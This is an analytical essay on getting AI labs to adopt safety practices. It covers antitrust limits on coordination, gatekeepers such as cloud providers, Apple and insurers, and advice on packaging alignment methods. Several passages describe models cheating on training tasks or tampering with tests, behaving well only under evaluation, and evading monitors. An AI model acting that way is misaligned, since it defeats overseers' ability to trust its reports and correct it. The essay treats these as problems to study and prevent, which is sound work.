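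A lab can adopt most of the practices in this section without an agreement with its competitors. It can watermark its text, publish a safety framework or admit outside evaluators on its own, and rivals can copy it. Antitrust law is therefore a poor excuse for not adopting these practices. It matters more for measures that a lab would take only if its competitors took them too.

### The waiver and the lawsuit

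Amodei wrote that coordinating on the pace of development would require an antitrust waiver from the US government. Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Constantin points out that the labs have nobody to ask for such a waiver in Europe, so a US waiver would solve only part of the problem.

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the alleged harm is to paying subscribers, presumably because they would get a worse product for their money.

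According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. It quotes Amodei's remark about the waiver and Altman's refusal to wait. Together, these can sound as if one company proposed a plan it knew needed permission and another accepted it without permission.

The statements could also have come from two executives who reached the same view and announced it separately. The plaintiffs need to show an agreement, and companies often copy each other without one. But even if the case fails, it may discourage labs from publicly supporting a rival's safety proposals, because chief executives now have to consider how such statements would read in court. Public support is one of the few ways competitors can encourage each other to adopt practices that sacrifice speed, users or secrecy.

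In July, Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a narrower, bipartisan bill that would let AI labs share information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). An exemption for sharing information would probably not cover an agreement to slow down.

Critics suspect that the labs have motives other than safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Mills reports a similar concern that the leading labs' safety proposals would protect them from smaller competitors. These concerns are reasonable, because an agreement to slow down would also reduce what each lab has to spend to keep up with the others. They would be less serious if the agreement covered only defined dangers, ended after a fixed time and allowed outsiders to check it.

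Many lawyers think an antitrust exemption is unnecessary for most safety work. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes allow more cooperation than the debate suggests. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about a formal exemption. Most opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators.

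In December 2024, regulators withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Felstead suggests restoring them with explicit protection for AI safety research. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the Federal Trade Commission, voted against the withdrawal, so the agency may be willing to restore them. Labs can ask the Department of Justice for its view of a particular plan before they carry it out.

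Guidance would help most with joint testing, incident reports and shared standards, which are already fairly easy to defend. It would help less with a pause. Guidance tells companies how regulators intend to apply the law, but it doesn't bind courts or stop customers from suing, as the four subscribers did.

Congress could give labs stronger antitrust protection by amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The act ensures that courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint projects, and it can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. But it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes an exception for restrictions tied to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, with a time limit and outside review. Labs could then agree to a short pause after a failed safety test, but not to a general slowdown.

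## How to package an alignment method so that labs adopt it

A researcher with a new alignment method can reduce the work it takes to try and increase what a lab gains by using it, but can't change antitrust law or make the labs slow down together. The history of security protocols is a useful guide to reducing that work and increasing that gain, but only where security protocols and alignment methods are alike.

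### Where the comparison holds

Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so a researcher can realistically talk to someone at each one. Security protocols, by contrast, had to spread among thousands of networks or millions of websites. A lab can also adopt a method for all its users at once, as Cloudflare can for its customers.

A lab can adopt most alignment methods on its own. Techniques that one party could adopt alone, such as protections against memory errors, are therefore better precedents than DNSSEC, which struggled for years to gain adoption. Shared tests are an exception, because each lab that joins makes them more useful. A buyer learns more from a test score if rival models have taken the same test.

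Labs reveal much less about their methods than websites do. Wickramasinghe and colleagues could tell from outside which encryption a million sites used, but nobody can reliably learn how a model was trained by questioning it. So the inventor of an alignment method may never find out whether the labs rejected it, forgot about it or never heard of it.

The benefit of an alignment method is also harder to verify than that of encryption. Anyone who records encrypted traffic can see that it is unreadable. But when Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its models, it found that its pre-release tests had not revealed such severe misalignment. Biased reasoning had become less common in its models over time, and Anthropic thinks updated training environments were responsible, but it has only some evidence for this. If a lab can't be sure which of its own changes helped, its rivals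 have even less reason to trust a published result.

### Who could do the browser's job

Browser makers could penalise unencrypted sites because their software stood between the sites and their visitors and could detect missing encryption on every visit. Nobody has both advantages with AI models, which labs often sell directly to users.

Cloud companies sell models from many developers and could refuse to carry unsafe ones. So far, Microsoft has mainly given its customers information. *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025) describes a ranking based on how often models comply with a public set of harmful requests, and a chart that compares safety with quality. Liu acknowledges that such benchmarks can overestimate or underestimate safety in real use. Microsoft says it has evaluated only the models it sells directly, which excludes Anthropic's.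 The ranking is more like the small search advantage Google gave HTTPS sites in 2014 than like a full-page warning.

Apple used a stronger penalty in January 2026, when it rejected an update to xAI's Grok app and threatened to remove the app from its store because Grok was still making sexualised images of people without their consent. Apple accepted a second version after xAI made more changes, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*. Apple could see this problem in the app's output, but it would have a much harder time noticing a model that sabotages research or behaves well only during tests.

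Large customers can also pressure a lab, but they may want fewer restrictions. The US Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the department within hours. In August a judge blocked the label, but Anthropic was still fighting another one under a different law, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The dispute was about permitted uses rather than training, but it shows how quickly a rival can make a deal with a customer that a lab has refused.

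Insurers have set safety standards in other industries. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) explains that cyber insurers now require protections such as a second proof of identity at login. But most insurers are pulling out of AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites news that US state regulators approved over 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from business policies. Labs already operate without full cover. OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. An insurer that covers so little of a lab's risk can't demand much of the lab in return.

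Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance can reduce harm where competition has made companies careless, provided the insurer monitors them closely. Otherwise, being insured may encourage them to take risks. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, suggests that labs could jointly own an insurer that covers catastrophes and requires safeguards from all of them. Insurers are exempt from much of US federal antitrust law, so this could avoid some of the legal risk of a direct agreement between labs. But Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to emerge without government intervention.

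Evaluators know more about the models than most other outsiders but have little power over the labs. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) can't compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out a plan to develop voluntary best practice with the labs. A realistic substitute for the browser would probably need an evaluator to detect the problem and a large seller or buyer to turn the model down because of it.

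### What a lab will give up for safety

In an essay for Redwood Research, Shlegeris describes a lab's choice with the *safety–usefulness tradeoff model*. In this model, a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and it adopts the methods that reduce risk the most within that limit. People who want more safety can try to raise the limit or reduce how much usefulness the methods sacrifice.

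Suppose a lab has a budget of 4. A monitoring system costs 1 and removes 10 units of risk, while a training method costs 4 and removes 20.

| Situation | What the lab adopts | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| As described | Training method | 20 |
| Budget rises to 5 | Both | 30 |
| Training method's cost falls to 3 | Both | 30 |

Better packaging has the same effect here as persuading the lab to care more about safety.

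Shlegeris applies the model to two kinds of developer. One shares the safety advocate's views but is in a hurry, perhaps because a less careful competitor is a year behind. The other cares less about the risks but will make concessions, for example to keep valued staff. In both cases, the person asking for safety measures wants ones that actually reduce risk, so a method that is easier to adopt helps.

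The model fails if the lab is trying to satisfy outsiders who have a different idea of safety. Suppose the lab in the example wants to reassure a public that can't observe its training or monitoring. A well-written safety report costs 1, removes no risk and reassures people more than either method would. The lab therefore publishes the report and adopts neither method, even if the training method becomes cheaper.

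Relying on gatekeepers to get labs to adopt safety methods is a problem because gatekeepers are outsiders. Apple's threat gave xAI a reason to satisfy Apple's reviewers, which is a narrower aim than making Grok safe. Shlegeris suggests choosing demands partly by how easy they are to get accepted, which depends on their cost and on whether outsiders can understand and verify them. He also prefers methods that still work when a company isn't very sincere about them. He favors AI control, which tries to prevent harm even from a model that intends it, partly because outsiders can test it more reliably than alignment.

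The model also assumes that labs notice good options. Neel Nanda, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that large companies are "not efficient markets internally". Hardly anyone has the job of looking for missed improvements across the whole company, so even a safety measure that nobody opposes may take years or never happen unless a safety team pushes for it. Google similarly found that many website owners had never thought about switching to HTTPS.

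### Advice for releasing a method

Nanda says the people who decide what goes into a leading model care about whether a technique solves a problem that matters to them, what side effects it has, what it costs to run, and how much work it takes to add. He is one employee at one company, but his list fits most of the adoption cases described so far.

| Advice | Support from AI labs | Support from security technology |
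|---|---|---|
| Measure the cost on a current model | Screening classifiers; Nanda's account | Protections against memory errors |
| Fit the lab's existing training | Teaching Claude reasons; inoculation prompting | Post-quantum key exchange |
| Release code, data and a test | RLHF; Petri | TCP/IP |
| Give the first adopter a benefit | RLHF; the Model Context Protocol | HTTPS |
| Make use visible from outside | No clear case | Browser warnings |
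| Make it the default in shared tools | No clear case | Hosting companies' control panels |

The advice on visibility and defaults therefore rests only on analogy.

**Researchers should measure a method's drawbacks on a current model.** Figures from an old model can mislead, since later models lost less capability from alignment training than InstructGPT did. Outsiders can rarely train a lab's best model, so they may have to use the best one whose parameters are public. They should also check for false alarms. According to Nanda, papers on monitoring frequently omit how often a monitor reacts to harmless requests, which a lab needs to know. He also told 80,000 Hours that monitoring has to be cheap, because doubling the cost of running Gemini would double Google's budget for it. Probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, are one cheap option. To meet its own safety framework,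 Anthropic accepted a high overhead for its first classifiers. For a lab without such a commitment, an added running cost close to zero is a safer target.

A method is easier for a lab to adopt if it fits the lab's existing training. Nanda imagines a "Golden Rule Gemini", in which engineers find the concept of being ethical inside the model and turn it up. This would take very little computing power, but the engineers would have to alter the highly optimised code that runs Gemini, and other teams that use the code may worry that the change will break something. A classifier that reads only the finished text meets less resistance, and extra training data adds almost nothing to the computing power needed to run the model.

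Inoculation prompting requires only a small change to the training prompt. A model that learns to cheat on training tasks can start to misbehave in other situations. To prevent this, developers add a line to the prompt that asks for the cheating, so that the model learns to treat cheating as a response to an unusual request. Telling the model to cheat whenever it could prevented the wider misbehaviour, but made it cheat more often in training. Telling it that its task was just to get past the grading program worked equally well against the wider misbehaviour, and Anthropic has begun to train Claude this way. Anthropic warns that an effective prompt can be hard to choose in advance, and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect.

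**Releasing code, data and a test.** Nanda finds it much easier to get a technique accepted if the code is already written than if busy engineers have to write it. Working code also helped TCP/IP, the internet's basic protocols. Bucknall and colleagues describe how a competing set, OSI, had the support of European governments and companies such as IBM. Its committees tried to finish the specifications before anyone had built working versions, whereas the internet's engineers required working code. By the early 1990s, many OSI committees were coordinating their work through email that ran on TCP/IP. But TCP/IP was already popular in universities, so working code was not its only advantage.

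A test lets a lab check a method on its own models. Anthropic released its testing tool Petri as open-source software in October 2025 and has used it to assess every new Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The AI Security Institute (AISI) made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that other companies will see the results as neutral. Adoption is also easier when people can use one part of a release without the rest, as they can with the evaluation software AISI publishes.

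An outsider can't add code to a lab's systems. Nanda advises producing results convincing enough for the lab's safety team to spend time on the method, and talking to people there throughout the research. A recent recruit may be more likely to reply than a senior manager, and can pass on a promising idea.

A safety method should benefit the first lab that adopts it. Nanda argues that safety work that doesn't make models more useful is probably bad safety work, since the point is to get models to do what people want. One of his examples is monitoring a model's chain of thought to catch it cheating on tasks. A lab can use this monitoring to improve its product today and later add checks for more dangerous behaviour to the same system, which is much easier than introducing a new one.

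Nanda says that a company facing an urgent problem usually just adds training data aimed at that problem, rather than developing a new method. This often works, but he doesn't think it would work for deception, so researchers need to prepare better methods in advance. Safety frameworks can create demand for these methods. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an early warning level for cyberattacks, interest in safeguards grew at Google before the model reached the level at which the company had promised to have them. If a method is ready by the time a model reaches that level, the lab may be able to release a model it would otherwise have to hold back.

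**Labs have more reason to adopt a method if outsiders can see that they use it.** Customers can't reward a lab for a method if they can't tell whether it works or whether the lab uses it. A public test can show how a model behaves, but not what happens inside the company. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* proposes that independent reviewers check whether labs follow their own frameworks. These reviews would reassure staff and outsiders, but they would cost money and could leak secrets or damage a lab's reputation.

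The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that when companies were scored on how well they kept their promises to the White House, they did best on measures for identifying AI-generated content, such as watermarks. This hints that companies are more likely to adopt visible measures, but the scores were based on public evidence, which favours such measures.

Shared tests are a more promising way to get an alignment method to labs than defaults in open-source training software. Labs train their models with private code, so no single library could spread a method to all of them, and such a default would mostly reach smaller developers. It might also spread slowly, as OpenSSL's post-quantum default did among people who run their own sites. Meridian Labs now offers Petri alongside Inspect, a popular evaluation tool, so a new test could reach people who already use that software.

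### One method, released in two ways

In an example with invented numbers, a method uses 5 million tokens of example conversations to train coding agents to admit failure instead of tampering with the tests that check their work. Before the training, an agent passes 70 per cent of the tasks in a benchmark, 62 per cent honestly and 8 per cent by cheating. Afterwards it passes 64 per cent, 62 per cent honestly and 2 per cent by cheating, so it has lost no real ability.

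In one version, the researchers publish only a paper that describes the method and reports the two benchmark scores. In the other, they also release the conversations, a training script, a test that separates honest passes from cheating, and figures on how often the agent gives up on tasks it could have done.

| Step | Paper alone | Ready-to-run release |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team hears about the method | By chance | From researchers who had asked for its advice |
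| Safety team tries it | Two people spend three weeks recreating the data | One person spends a day |
| Safety team estimates the cost | Benchmark score falls by 6 points | Honest passes stay at 62% |
| Product team adds it to a new model | Needs to measure side effects first | Has figures, but must check that it works with the lab's other training |
| Lab keeps using it | Outsiders wouldn't notice if it stopped | A public score would probably get worse |

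Adoption would probably stall when the safety team considers trying the method. A team with 30 working days a quarter for outside ideas can test one paper like this or 30 releases that take a day each. Even if someone recreates the data, the lower benchmark score may put the lab off.

The ready-to-run release would get further, but could easily stall with the product team. If the lab's own reinforcement learning still rewards agents for cheating on tests, it may undo the new training. The researchers can't fix this because they can't see the lab's training tasks. They need an advocate inside the lab who can get the faulty tasks fixed, or a large customer who demands a lower rate of cheating.

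### Objections to relying on voluntary adoption

Optional safety methods may slow down only the careful labs. Reckless labs ignore them, pull ahead and attract more investment, so better safety research could leave a more reckless lab in the lead.

A lab that adopts expensive methods risks falling behind its competitors, and small costs can add up too. Ten methods that each raise a model's cost by 2 per cent raise it by about 22 per cent in total. Methods that cost nothing or improve the product don't carry this risk, and good packaging can bring more methods into that group. But packaging can't do much for a practice such as delaying a release, where the delay itself is the disadvantage. A rule that applies to every lab would handle that better.

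*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability. Some of those methods may have been hard to use, in which case packaging would help. But a lab with no reason to prevent a particular harm will probably ignore even a free and convenient method.

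Labs may also choose cheap methods over better ones. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares alignment techniques by the conditions under which they fail. Two of the techniques with the fewest weaknesses are Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals, and IDA, which uses many copies of a trusted model to help train a stronger one. Both are expensive, and labs are unlikely to pay for them because they fear falling behind.

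If a lab instead uses several methods that take few resources, its protection depends on whether they fail together. Suppose each of three methods fails 10 per cent of the time. All three fail at once only 0.1 per cent of the time if the failures are independent, but 10 per cent of the time if they all fail for the same reason. In the second case, the lab may think it is much safer than it is.

A method that is easy to adopt can weaken the case for a stronger one, as free certificates probably did to DANE in web security. Still, the web is much safer with HTTPS than it was while engineers waited for something better. The sensible response is to develop low-overhead methods that fail for different reasons, and to keep reducing the overhead of the stronger ones. Anthropic's classifiers show how much overhead can fall in a year.

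If a method is easy to adopt, labs may use it to look safer without becoming safer. Thousands of domain owners adopted DMARC, an email authentication standard, but set it to take no action against emails that failed its checks. A lab could likewise run a popular test, publish a good score and change very little. Insurers might not prevent this. Trout describes how some cyber insurers provided lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This reduced the risk of a lawsuit but made it harder for the company to learn from the attack.

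Tests can also miss serious problems even when a lab is sincere, as Anthropic's did before its cybersecurity incidents. The company has since added tests for the behaviour it missed, including a faulty hacking exercise that an agent can't solve without breaking the rules. An independent organisation can make cheating harder by keeping some scenarios secret and replacing them regularly. A model trained merely to pass the public scenarios would probably do much worse on the secret ones.
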